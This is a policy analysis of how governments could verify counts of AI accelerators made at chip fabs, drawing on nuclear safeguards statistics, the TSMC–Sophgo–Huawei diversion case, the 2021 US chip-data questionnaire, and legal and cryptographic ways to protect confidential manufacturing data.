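Nuclear inspectors have a long-established method for deciding when a difference in the accounts is too large to ignore. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare how much uranium and plutonium they hold and where. IAEA inspectors then count and weigh items, take samples for laboratories, and put seals and cameras on stored material so that they don't have to measure it again. For each part of a plant they calculate:

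Unexplained difference = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The IAEA calls the result "material unaccounted for". Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships 7,900. It should have 600 left, but inspectors measure 560, so 40 kilograms are unaccounted for.

A 40-kilogram shortfall in a plant's accounts for 8,000 kilograms of plutonium could be measurement error rather than theft. Plutonium in a processing plant is often dissolved in liquid or stuck in pipes, and each measurement has an error. If the combined standard error is 1%, or 80 kilograms, a difference of 40 kilograms is unremarkable. But the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so the plant's accounts could not rule out the loss of several bombs' worth. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and checks of the plant's design.

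The same reasoning gives the smallest shortfall in chips that officials could expect to notice. Suppose a country makes 500,000 accelerators a year, and officials compare the reported number with an estimate from independent records that has a standard error of 3%, or 15,000 accelerators.

Officials first have to decide how often they are willing to raise a false alarm. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the company is honest, the estimate will exceed the report by more than 1.645 standard errors only 5% of the time. They therefore investigate any gap above 1.645 × 15,000, or about 24,700 accelerators. But a company that hid exactly 24,700 would escape half the time, because the error is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. To be caught 95% of the time, the shortfall has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

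(1.645 + 1.645) × 15,000 ≈ 49,000 accelerators

| Accelerators left out of the report | Chance that officials investigate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 10,000 | 16% |
| 25,000 | 51% |
| 35,000 | 75% |
| 49,000 | 95% |

A company would therefore have a good chance of hiding 10,000 accelerators, 2% of the country's output. xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest AI cluster in the world in early 2025, had 200,000 H100s, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the US think tank CSIS. A shortfall of 49,000 accelerators, about the smallest that this test would probably catch, could supply a quarter of a cluster that size.

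The detection limit is proportional to the standard error. It would be about 16,000 accelerators with an error of 1%, and about 164,000, a third of the country's output, with an error of 10%. For accelerators with several dies, estimates from good dies alone could easily be as uncertain as the 10% case, because packaging yields vary widely. The packager's count would then improve detection more than any refinement of the fab's figures.

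Waiting for more data helps if the errors are independent from year to year. Over four years, the standard error of the total doubles to 30,000, while a steady shortfall grows fourfold. A company that hid 25,000 accelerators a year, with an even chance of escaping detection in any one year, would very probably be caught by the end of the fourth year. By then, the oldest hidden chips would be nearing the end of their useful lives. Waiting doesn't help if the same wrong yield goes into the estimate every year, because that error grows as fast as the shortfall.

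Testing more often catches a sudden change sooner, but it also produces more false alarms. With 20 chip designs and a test every quarter, officials would run 80 tests a year, and about four reports from honest companies would fail. An alarm is therefore only a reason to ask for lot records and stock counts, and a penalty would need better evidence.

### Counting by serial number

The 3% error comes from estimating yields and timing. Chips can be counted individually, unlike plutonium in solution, and an exact list of serial numbers allows a much more precise test. Baker points out that US and Soviet inspectors used serial numbers to track missiles, and that the IAEA uses them for nuclear fuel assemblies.

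Baker describes a proposal by Shavit in which inspectors pick identifiers at random from the list of AI chips at a site, and the operator has to produce those chips. If 49,000 of the 500,000 listed chips are missing, a random sample of 30 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 5,000 are missing, a sample of 300 gives the same chance. The statistical balance would detect a shortfall of 5,000 only about 10% of the time.

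However, sampling entries from the list cannot reveal an accelerator that a factory made but never recorded. To find one, inspectors would also have to choose machines in a data center and look up their numbers on the list. Baker includes this in a separate kind of inspection, in which inspectors count the chips in server rooms and examine the identifiers of some of them.

Both tests assume that a serial number belongs to one chip. The Information, as quoted by CSIS, reported that smugglers who learned of an upcoming inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other servers. An inspector who only read the labels would have found nothing missing. An identifier therefore has to be hard to copy, and preferably part of the chip itself.

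Serial numbers are also less useful inside the fab, where the unit is a wafer and most dies haven't yet been assigned to a specific product. The simplest arrangement would be to balance the counts of wafers and dies up to packaging, then list individual chips, with an owner registry that could keep the list up to date.

### Baker's scheme for finding hidden output

Neither a balance nor a serial number can expose wafers that a fab leaves out of every record. Baker sets out a scheme for this case, as part of an imagined treaty under which states would report their advanced AI chips and the machines that make them to an international organisation. To detect a fab that declares its machines but reports too little output, Baker combines three measures:

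| Measure | What inspectors would learn | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments on the chip-making machines or their power supply | How many wafers the line processed | Which product each wafer carried |
| Records of the fab's purchases | Whether it bought more material than its reported output needs | Whether the extra went into test wafers or storage |
| Monitoring of everything that leaves the plant | Whether unreported wafers are going out | Where the reported wafers end up |

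Instruments on the production equipment would give the most direct evidence of a false total. A lithography scanner has to expose every wafer many times, so its exposure count would be hard to reconcile with a report that left out a thousand wafers. The count would not show that the fab had reported an accelerator die as a phone chip, unless the instrument also recorded which pattern the scanner used.

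Purchasing records are easier to get because the supplier also has a copy. Blank wafers are the obvious item to check, since each wafer start uses one, but fabs also use many for testing. A fab that reported 30,000 starts and bought 40,000 blank wafers might be hiding output or bringing up a new process.

Monitoring factory exits has a Cold War precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union each stationed 30 monitors outside missile assembly plants to check that no banned missile left. The monitors could ignore anything too small to hold a missile. Wafers are much smaller, so inspectors at a fab would have to open almost everything. At 60 dies per wafer, a 70% die yield and a 97% packaging yield, the logic dies for 49,000 single-die accelerators fit on about 1,200 wafers, or 49 standard carriers, which one truck could carry.

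A company could also hide machines at a declared fab, or a state could hide a whole fab. Baker suggests looking for hidden machines through on-site inspections, checks of the building's layout and records of equipment sales, and for hidden fabs through satellites, suppliers' records and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. Suppliers' records should work well for the most advanced generations, because most of them use extreme ultraviolet scanners, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. These records would work less well for Huawei's accelerators, which use 7-nanometre processes, because, as Patel and colleagues note, some of ASML's older scanners can also make chips of that class.

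The history of nuclear inspections suggests that hidden sites deserve as much attention as false accounts. Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. The system's failures were at facilities that states had never declared. In three of the four countries where the IAEA investigated such sites, it learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. An advanced fab is much harder to conceal than a small reactor, but Baker's evidence suggests that clean accounts from declared fabs would not prove that no others exist.

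Baker wrote the scheme to show that methods from nuclear arms control could, in principle, make a count of AI chips reliable, and he states that it is "not a policy suggestion". He tentatively considers the system highly reliable because its measures overlap, so a cheater would have to defeat several at once. No fab has tried it, and the success of similar methods with missiles and fuel rods is only indirect evidence that they would work for wafers.

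Cost is the main practical objection. Baker estimates that inspecting AI chips in data centers would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less, but the estimate doesn't cover instruments or monitors at fabs. Stopping a production line is expensive because a fab that makes 20,000 wafers a month produces about $12 million worth a day, at the $18,500 that Epoch AI assumes for a 4-nanometre wafer. A surprise inspection that halted a scanner could therefore cost a lot, though fitting a sensor during planned maintenance might cost very little.

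Fabs would also resist letting outsiders and unfamiliar devices near their machines, because both can contaminate a wafer and reveal how a process works. Baker acknowledges that inspecting the machines could be much more disruptive than inspecting finished chips and could raise stronger secrecy concerns. A government checking its domestic fabs should start with the purchasing records, which it can check without installing equipment in the plant, and consider installing instruments only if the packaging and memory figures don't match.

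### The Sophgo case

All of these measures test how many chips a fab made. In the best-known failure of recent years, the fab knew what it had made, but the chips apparently ended up with a different company from the one that had ordered them.

The United States put Huawei on a trade restriction list in 2019. TSMC says it has not supplied the company since September 2020. In autumn 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, then Huawei's most advanced AI accelerator, and found a die that TSMC had made. According to The Japan Times (2024), TechInsights told TSMC before publishing its findings, and TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department. Taipei Times (2024) reported that TSMC confirmed the notification on October 23.

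News reports differ slightly on what prompted the notice. Li, in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*, mentions the teardown but also writes that TSMC reported the matter after receiving a suspicious order for a chip resembling Huawei's. Either way, the chip's design prompted the warning, and there is no sign that anyone had noticed a discrepancy in TSMC's production figures.

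The customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. People familiar with the Commerce Department's investigation told Reuters that the chip TSMC had made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's 910B (*TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, Claims Journal, 2025). TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei.

Estimates of the number of dies range from 2 million to 3 million:

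| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Lennart Heim of RAND, a US research institute | Nearly 3 million |
| US government officials, speaking to CSIS | More than 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | More than 2.9 million |

Heim's figure comes from the Reuters report, and the officials' figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, which quotes CSIS. The figures are for slightly different things, since Heim counted dies that matched Sophgo's design and "likely ended up with Huawei", while the officials said that Huawei had all the dies in their count.

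Huawei could use the dies for years. Patel and colleagues call them a "die bank" and estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 accelerators in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Both numbers would have been much lower without the bank. In October 2025, a year after TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had also found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer 910C.

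In response, the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop shipping AI chips of the 7-nanometre generation or more advanced to China. In January 2025, it put Sophgo on the same restricted list as Huawei and issued the foundry rule that contains section 743.9. By April 2025, TSMC faced a possible penalty of more than $1 billion, because the rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. Claims Journal reported that the department had taken no public action against TSMC by then, and none appears to have become public since.

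### What routine reports would have shown

Suppose that TSMC had been filing the draft reporting form for Sophgo's die throughout this period, and had filled it in honestly.

| Field | What TSMC could have entered | What officials could have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Sophgo's die, with the performance that Sophgo stated | Whether the chip was over the limit, if Sophgo told the truth |
| Good dies | Two to three million in total | That one design was running in very large volume |
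| Recipient | Sophgo, or the packager that it named | Nothing about Huawei |
| Destination | China | That the dies were going to a restricted market |

TSMC's reported figures for wafers started, working dies and dies delivered would have been consistent with each other, and a count of its stock would have confirmed them. The instruments, purchasing records and monitors at the gate in Baker's scheme would have confirmed them too.

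The volume and the destination might still have raised questions. If each wafer yielded 50 good dies, 2.9 million dies would take 58,000 wafers, all of one design, for a company based in China. Heim argued that TSMC should not have made the chip for such a company, because the design was meant for AI and Huawei might get it. A regulator who saw those quantities every quarter could have asked Sophgo who was buying the finished products and how many. To support a false answer, Sophgo would have needed invoices, servers and customers, all of which officials could check.

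TSMC could have checked more than the form by comparing designs. The chip closely resembled the Ascend 910, which TSMC had once made, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. TSMC may therefore have had the older design on file, and software that compared each new layout with restricted customers' past designs might have flagged the order before production began. A designer could evade this check by changing the layout, but redesigning a large die takes time and money.

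Comparing memory deliveries with die deliveries would also have helped. A 910B uses four HBM stacks, so 2.9 million dies would need about 11.6 million stacks. If Sophgo was receiving dies but no memory, while another company was buying memory but no dies, the mismatch would have suggested that the two were supplying the same product. There is no public information on whether the purchases were split this way. Patel and colleagues write that Samsung sold HBM to Chinese customers that passed it on to Huawei, which suggests that the names on the memory orders could mislead officials too. More than half of Samsung's deliveries came in December 2024, after TSMC had already cut Sophgo off, so the comparison would have shown the full extent only late.

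When a report names a false customer, the decisive evidence usually comes from tracing the chips after delivery. TechInsights opened a finished product and recognised the die inside. Regulators could do this routinely by buying accelerators on the open market and comparing their dies with images that fabs had filed in confidence. The method is inexpensive and doesn't depend on anyone's paperwork, but it detects the diversion only after the chips are in use.

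US investigators have also used sales records and visits to investigate Megaspeed, a Singapore company they suspect of diverting finished Nvidia chips. They asked Nvidia for its sales records and then inspected Megaspeed's premises with the Singapore police, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The US statement on the investigation announced no charges against Megaspeed.

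The foundry rule instead requires checks on the customer before production. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, this greatly reduces the risk that designers will pass off controlled chips as uncontrolled ones, but it is uncertain whether BIS has the capacity to enforce the rule.

The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, a Reuters report from November 2026, cites a source who said some Chinese designers of AI chips could still use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until that month. TSMC had been allowed to check certain Chinese designs itself and clear those below the limits. Reuters could not verify how the designers had obtained their chips.

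A new BIS rule ended this arrangement on November 19, 2026. Designers based in China, or with a parent company there, can now overcome the presumption that their advanced chips are controlled only if BIS has authorised or approved them, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). TSMC now also examines customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in other countries.

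Production reports lack these facts, and a regulator would need them alongside the wafer counts to catch another case like Sophgo's. Collecting them can delay shipments to honest customers. TSMC reportedly put several shipments on hold while it reviewed them under the new rule, including some for designers outside China.

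## Protecting manufacturers' and customers' confidential data

The checks that might have exposed Sophgo's orders depend on data that chip companies keep confidential. Yields, lot records and customer names help officials find false reports, but they would also help competitors, customers and stock traders. When the US government asked for similar data in 2021, several of the largest chipmakers responded but left out the most useful parts. A compulsory count would need clear rules on who can see each type of data, and companies would have to trust those rules.

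### What each figure would reveal

| Figure | What it reveals | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Die yield | How mature a process is and what each working die costs | Rival foundries, customers negotiating prices |
| Wafer starts by product | When a product will launch and in what volume | Rival designers, investors |
| Sales by customer | Which customers a foundry depends on | Other customers, investors, governments that impose sanctions |
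| Stock on hand | Whether a company is short of chips or struggling to sell them | Buyers negotiating prices |

Yield directly affects the cost of each working die. At the $18,500 that Epoch AI assumes for a 4-nanometre wafer with 60 dies, a working die costs $617 at a 50% yield and $440 at 70%. A rival foundry that knew the yield could work out how low it had to bid to win the order. A designer usually knows the yield on its own chips, but it could use other designers' yields to argue for a better price.

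Wafer starts are most valuable to investors. In the draft reporting form, an example line with invented figures lists 12,000 wafer starts for a single-die accelerator. At a 70% die yield and a 97% packaging yield, they would produce about 489,000 accelerators, or about $12 billion of sales at $25,000 each. The designer would report those sales to its shareholders at least half a year later, so anyone who saw the line before then could trade on it.

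Data on how much of a chipmaker's sales go to each customer can also move stock prices. Apple accounted for a quarter of TSMC's sales in 2021, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). A later report that put the figure at 20% would suggest that Apple expected weaker sales or had found another supplier, before either company had announced anything.

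Chipmakers also worry about how their customers would react. Samsung sources quoted by Kim (2021), in *Korea backs Samsung, SK over US moves for defense law*, said that buyers such as Apple and Tesla each have their own prices and specifications, so sharing the data could weaken Korean chipmakers in price talks. A source quoted by Lee and Yang (2021), in *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data*, said that memory makers have more to lose than foundries from a leak about stock and prices, because many devices use the same memory design. A buyer who knows that a supplier has full warehouses can wait for a lower price.

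### The 2021 questionnaire

In 2021, a worldwide chip shortage forced carmakers to halt production, and the US Commerce Department wanted to find the bottlenecks and any hoarding. On September 23, its officials met with TSMC, Samsung, Intel and other companies and asked the industry to complete a voluntary questionnaire by November 8.

In its *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), the Bureau of Industry and Security put 13 questions to companies that make or supply chips and 13 to companies that buy them. It asked makers to list the products with the largest order backlogs and, for each one, the past month's sales, the places of fabrication and packaging, the top three customers and each customer's share of sales. Other questions covered inventories of finished, unfinished and incoming products, lead times in 2019 and 2021 for every phase of production,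 spare capacity and plans to expand. The Bureau did not ask about wafer starts or yields, which a compute count would need.

Companies could mark their answers as confidential, but they then had to justify the secrecy and file a second version for the public docket.

The Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned from the start that she might use the Defense Production Act to force companies to answer. She spoke of "other tools in our tool box" and said she hoped not to need them, according to Reuters, as quoted in The Nation Thailand's *Samsung, SK hynix withhold key data in US request* (2021).

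In Taiwan, TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, told reporters that the company "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data". The economics ministry said Taiwanese chipmakers would not provide trade secrets without their customers' consent. An opposition leader asked whether TSMC would remain competitive if it supplied everything Washington wanted, and an investor petitioned a court to stop TSMC from giving customer names to foreign governments. In late October, Caixin's *Top Chipmaker TSMC Rebuffs U.S. Request for Supply Chain Information* (2021) reported that TSMC had said it would "never" provide confidential client information.

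South Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, met the US trade representative in Paris on October 5 and expressed "grave concerns" about the scope of the request and the trade secrets it covered. Kim's industry sources also suspected that the answers could give Intel an advantage, because Washington was supporting Intel's foundry business. This concern would be stronger today, because the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025 and would be collecting data from Intel's competitors, Samsung and TSMC.

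An analyst quoted by Lee and Yang saw geopolitical risks in giving the United States information about Chinese customers. The Japan Times also reported concern in China that Washington could use the information to impose sanctions on Chinese firms. A compute count couldn't avoid this problem, because part of its purpose is to show where AI chips go.

By the deadline most of the big producers had replied, but with gaps:

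| Company | What it withheld |
|---|---|
| TSMC | All customer-specific information |
| Samsung | Customer information and inventory volumes; it also marked its whole submission confidential |
| SK Hynix | Customer information; it gave inventory by type of use, such as computers, instead of by product |
| Tower Semiconductor | Backlogs, product attributes and recent sales; it described its customers only by industry |
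| ASE | Most columns of the public form; it attached a data sheet that the public could not open |

*Samsung and SK Ultimately Submit Semiconductor Data*, by Kim, Kim and Jung, details the Korean submissions and reports that Hyundai and Kia decided not to answer after consulting their government. TSMC's public answers included a sales forecast of $56.6 billion for the year. According to Taipei Times, the company had given investors a similar forecast a month earlier, so this part of the filing gave the public almost no new information.

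Samsung said that its contracts barred it from naming customers, and that it had left the names out after discussing the matter with the Commerce Department. This suggests that officials accepted the omission. Raimondo praised the companies for their cooperation but kept open the possibility of further action.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reported more than 150 responses, including one from nearly every major producer, and rated both their quantity and quality as high. Kim and colleagues had counted 189 submissions on the government's website at the deadline, possibly because some were duplicates. The published summary gave medians and broad findings, not individual companies' answers. Median demand for the chips that buyers highlighted was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019, and buyers' median stock of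 the scarcest chips had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than five. The main bottleneck was a lack of wafer production capacity. The department was still pursuing companies that had not replied or had given answers with little detail, but it doesn't appear to have used the Defense Production Act to compel responses.

The voluntary request worked reasonably well for its purpose. A median based on dozens of buyers barely changes if one of them skips a question, and the department could identify the scarcest types of chip without knowing who bought them. A compute count would fail under the same conditions because it needs exact figures from a few companies and would have to link them to customers. If TSMC withheld customer data, the count would be missing the buyers of nearly all the world's AI logic dies.

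The threat of compulsion seems to have persuaded companies to reply, but not to reveal more. The department never compelled them, so it is hard to judge what that would have achieved. Its foundry reporting rule is only a partial guide because it exempts the largest designers.

Mandatory reporting would also remove one of the companies' stronger reasons for withholding data, their confidentiality agreements with customers. A foundry that volunteers a customer's name may breach its contract, but these agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires, so a mandatory report is easier to defend to customers. However, the legal order must be valid where the company keeps the data, and in 2021 most of the relevant data belonged to fabs outside the United States.

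### How American law protects the data

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request records from a US agency. The act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, as well as records that another law keeps secret. Several such laws could apply to fab reports:

| Law | Information it covers | Sharing with a foreign government or treaty body |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Licence applications and required reports, including foundry reports | No clause provides for it |
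| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Answers to compulsory industry surveys | No clause provides for it |
| Trade Secrets Act | Business secrets that federal employees learn at work | Only if another law authorises it |
| Statistical-confidentiality law | Answers that companies give for statistics only | Only with the company's consent and the agency head's approval |
| Outbound investment law of 2025 | Filings about certain investments abroad | Allies and partners, under confidentiality |

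The export-control law's confidentiality clause fits fab reports best. The clause, in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section, covers information that companies submit under a "reporting requirement". The Commerce Secretary can release this information to the public only after deciding that release is in the national interest. The chairman or the senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can also obtain the information, and the full committee can then disclose it after finding that secrecy harms the national interest.

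The department has interpreted this secrecy broadly. In a case under the previous export law, reproduced by Justia, it refused even to name the holders of export licences, because the names could reveal competitively significant facts when combined with other available information. A list of a foundry's customers would reveal at least as much.

It is less clear whether officials could show these reports to another government. The clause forbids "public disclosure", and a confidential transfer to a foreign ministry is arguably not public. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* similarly concluded that the older law barred release to the public but not to other federal agencies. However, that opinion concerned American agencies, and the current law's sharing provisions also mention only American bodies.

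The Trade Secrets Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, makes the gap more serious. Under the Act, a federal employee commits a crime by revealing business secrets in any way "not authorized by law". The Act covers a company's processes, operations and confidential statistics, which would include yields and wafer counts. An official would need a statute or treaty that permitted sending this data abroad, and a loose reading of the export-control clause would offer little protection against prosecution.

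Section 705 of the Defense Production Act gives similar protection to compulsory surveys. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidential information* (2015), BIS treats every survey answer as confidential. Only the under secretary who runs the bureau can release an answer, and only after finding that withholding it would harm national defense. A deliberate leak carries a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine is very small compared with the $12 billion of future sales that one line of the reporting form could reveal, although insider-trading law would also apply to anyone who traded on the information.

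Congress had set the act to expire on September 30, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* gives the new date as September 30, 2026, and describes a bill that would add five years. Section 705 extends the power to collect information for two years after the act lapses, so a lapse might not end the surveys immediately.

The statistical-confidentiality law offers companies the strongest promise. According to the National Academies' *Protection of the Confidentiality of Data Providers' Information*, an agency can't reveal an identifiable answer to outsiders without the respondent's informed consent and the agency head's authorisation, and an employee who leaks one faces up to five years in prison. The law's original version, the U.S. Congress' *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002*, classes any regulatory or law-enforcement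 use that affects a particular respondent as "nonstatistical". BIS therefore could not see the entry of a fab that seemed to be lying. Treaty inspectors could see it only with the fab's consent, which a fab with something to hide would refuse.

The U.S. Code's *Exemption from disclosure* (2025), which protects filings about outbound investment, lets the government share information with a foreign government entity of an ally or partner when national security requires it, subject to confidentiality. A similar clause for fab reports would allow exchanges with Taiwan, Japan or the Netherlands, but not with China, with which an AI agreement might matter most, or with an international inspectorate.

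### Foreign-owned fabs

A fab in Arizona or Texas has to obey American law whoever owns it. But a foreign parent company may keep some of the records at home, and some of the information may have come from there. TSMC's Arizona fab runs processes the company developed in Taiwan, so anyone who sees its yields learns something about Taiwanese technology.

Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to set prison terms of up to 12 years for passing trade secrets in "national core key technologies" to foreign parties. These technologies include advanced chipmaking. The offence covers secrets stolen or revealed without permission, so a company that files its own data with a regulator is probably safe. An engineer in Taiwan who sent yield records to American officials without the company's approval might be prosecuted. The need for customers' consent, which the economics ministry raised in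 2021, may be a bigger obstacle in practice, although Taipei Times reported that by the deadline the minister had said she would not intervene in how companies answered.

South Korean law is harder to assess. Companies must get government approval, or at least notify the government, before they export "national core technology", which includes advanced memory and foundry processes. Wafer counts would probably fall outside this category because they describe output more than technology. But in 2018, after former workers and others asked to see workplace safety reports on air quality at Samsung's chip plants, the trade ministry found that the reports contained national core technology. Yields might therefore qualify too.

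These laws would matter less if the reporting duty covered only records of production in the United States and the fab had to keep a complete copy in the country, because the parent company would not need to send anything from abroad. But the regulator could not then compare Arizona's yields with those of the same process in Taiwan, which would be a useful check on an implausible figure.

### Ways to limit what others learn

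#### Publishing only totals

Adding companies' figures together hides each one when there are many companies of similar size. The Commerce Department's summary could rely on this, but a count of AI chips would cover only a handful of companies. Suppose three designers order dies equivalent to 360,000, 32,000 and 8,000 H100s from domestic fabs, and the government publishes only the total of 400,000. The second designer can subtract its own 32,000 and estimate the largest designer's figure at 368,000, about 2% too high.

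Statistical offices use a simple test for this problem, often called the p-percent rule. If T is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the second company's estimate of the largest is T − x₂, which is too high by T − x₁ − x₂. The office withholds the total if this error is too small:

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ 100) × x₁

With p at 10, the limit in the example is 36,000 and the error is only 8,000, so the office would not publish the total. If there were only two designers, each could calculate the other's figure exactly. For AI chips, the rule would probably block most quarterly totals for domestic production. A total for the national stock would be safer, since it combines many owners and several years of purchases.

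Combining the figures into totals does not reduce accuracy if officials see the separate figures first. If an industry body added them up first, officials could not compare each designer's chips with its memory purchases.

#### Reporting computing power instead of yields

A fab or designer could do the multiplication itself and report only the computing power it produced, without revealing its yield or product mix. But if the company also reports wafers by product, others can calculate its yield. For example, 10,000 wafers with 60 dies each and an output of 407,000 H100s imply a combined yield of 68%.

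The greater loss is in checking, because comparing a report with memory deliveries requires knowing which accelerators the memory went into. Suppose a designer received 5 million HBM stacks. That is enough for 1 million H100s at five stacks each, or for 625,000 B200s at eight stacks each, which equal about 1.58 million H100-equivalents. If the designer made only B200s but reported 1 million H100-equivalents without naming a product, the false figure would match the memory records, and about 580,000 H100-equivalents would stay hidden.

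Reporting yields in bands is a milder option. If the official knows only that the yield on the 10,000 wafers is between 65% and 75%, the estimate ranges from 378,000 to 437,000 accelerators, about 7% either side of the midpoint. That is acceptable for a national total but too coarse to detect that a few per cent are missing.

#### An independent custodian

A body outside the ministries could receive the full reports, run the comparisons and give the ministries only the totals and any alarms. When two rivals plan a merger, competition lawyers similarly have a separate team see both sides' prices and give the managers only a summary. An outside body would also ease the concern about the government's stake in Intel.

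Having a private custodian hold the records would not make the count less accurate, because the custodian would see every entry. However, the government could no longer look for patterns itself, and the custodian would probably lack the intelligence reports that might raise suspicion about an ordinary-looking customer. An official who knew that a shell company was close to Huawei would have to ask the custodian the right question. The custodian would also be an attractive target for hackers, because it would hold every company's secrets. The Trade Secrets Act is aimed mainly at federal employees, so a private custodian would need a contract or a new law with equivalent penalties.

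#### Delayed release

Most of the confidential data loses value with time. If a government published wafer starts six or seven months late, the accelerators from those wafers would already be on sale, and competitors would learn little.

The harm from delaying the data depends on who has to wait. If only the public waits, officials can still check everything on time, and the published figures are merely out of date. Epoch AI estimates that additions of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a six-month-old production figure is about 37% below the current rate of production. If a treaty partner also has to wait, it might not learn of a sudden increase until the chips are already running.

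#### Cryptographic commitments

A company can also commit to its figures now and reveal them only if someone challenges them. It adds a long random number to each record and puts both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a short fingerprint. The company publishes the fingerprint and keeps the record and random number private. If an inspector later asks for them, the inspector can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the published fingerprint. Changing even one digit of the record would produce a different fingerprint. Without the random number, an outsider could quickly work out a wafer count by trying every possible value, because there are so few.

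A fab that completes 20,000 wafers a month would publish about 800 fingerprints, one for each lot of 25 wafers. Inspectors could check the records of 50 lots chosen at random, and the records of the other 750 would stay secret.

Some commitments can also be added together without being opened. Each fab takes its figure m and a secret random number r and publishes:

C = g^m × h^r

Here g and h are fixed public numbers, and the calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a very large prime. They have to be chosen so that nobody knows which power of g gives h, because a fab with that knowledge could open its commitment to any figure it liked. Multiplying three fabs' commitments adds their exponents:

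C₁ × C₂ × C₃ = g^(m₁ + m₂ + m₃) × h^(r₁ + r₂ + r₃)

If the fabs then reveal only the two sums, anyone can confirm that the total matches the commitments. Each fab must also prove that its figure isn't negative, because a negative figure could secretly cancel part of another fab's output. With only two fabs, each could still work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total.

Commitments preserve exact figures, but they show only that a record hasn't changed since the fab filed it. They don't detect records that were false when filed or wafers that the fab never recorded. When inspectors open a lot's record, they still need a physical wafer, a packager's receipt or a memory invoice to compare it with. There seems to be no published trial of such a scheme at a chip factory.

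For a domestic count, the least damaging approach is probably to have companies send full reports to one small office and to publish only totals, six months later. This loses no accuracy, and the office could still compare dies with memory. Commitments would be more useful for foreign partners, because they have less reason to trust that office and companies have less reason to trust them.

### How treaties protect commercial data

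Two arms-control systems have collected commercially sensitive data for decades, and they limit disclosure in different ways.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare civilian plants that make or use certain chemicals. Declarations go to the Technical Secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and other member states can see them. To protect companies, the treaty lets them declare some quantities in broad ranges. For example, a plant that makes one of the more common listed chemicals can report that it produced between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes. During an inspection, a company can cover equipment unrelated to the treaty, and inspectors can set their analysers to show only whether a listed chemical is present.

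The U.S. law on the convention lets this system work in a way that the export-control law does not. Under the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* section, the government must give the required information to the Secretariat and other member states under the treaty's confidentiality rules, and the information is exempt from public-records requests. Before publishing a company's data in the national interest, the government normally has to give the company 30 days' notice and hear its objections. Leaking is punishable by up to five years in prison, and these provisions also apply to the Secretariat's staff. A law for fab reports could copy most of these rules.

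States give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) exact figures for their nuclear material. The agency may not pass these to other states, though its governing board receives what it needs to judge compliance. It can publish summaries only if the states concerned agree. A state can ask inspectors to study especially sensitive plant designs on its own premises, so that the agency never holds a copy. In the early 1980s, countries with uranium centrifuge plants also agreed to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls at short notice, but only a limited number of times, because the machines were secret.

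The chemical system shares broad ranges widely, while the nuclear one gives precise figures to a few people. Ranges suit chemicals because inspectors mainly want to know whether a plant is making something forbidden, and the tonnage matters less. A count of computing power needs accurate quantities, and a range from 1,000 to 10,000 wafers would leave the total uncertain by a factor of ten. The nuclear model therefore suits fab records better, and for yields in particular, inspectors could read the figures at the fab without taking them away.

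Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has kept all its information confidential. The IAEA's confidential reports on Iran regularly reach news agencies within hours of going to its board. In 2012, hackers broke into an old IAEA server and published the contact details of more than 100 nuclear experts. In 2018, Dutch authorities expelled four Russian intelligence officers after catching them with equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network. A year later, an internal OPCW document about an attack in the Syrian city of Douma leaked, and an inquiry found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality.

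These incidents concerned diplomacy and investigations. There is no well-known case of a company's trade secrets leaking from either body, but a company that suffered such a leak would have little reason to announce it. Fab data would also create a risk of insider trading. Stock traders would have little use for a list of chemical plants, but next quarter's wafer starts for a large AI chip designer would be worth a great deal to them. Inspectors and their staff would therefore need strict limits on trading as well as secrecy rules.

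## Using factory records in international declarations

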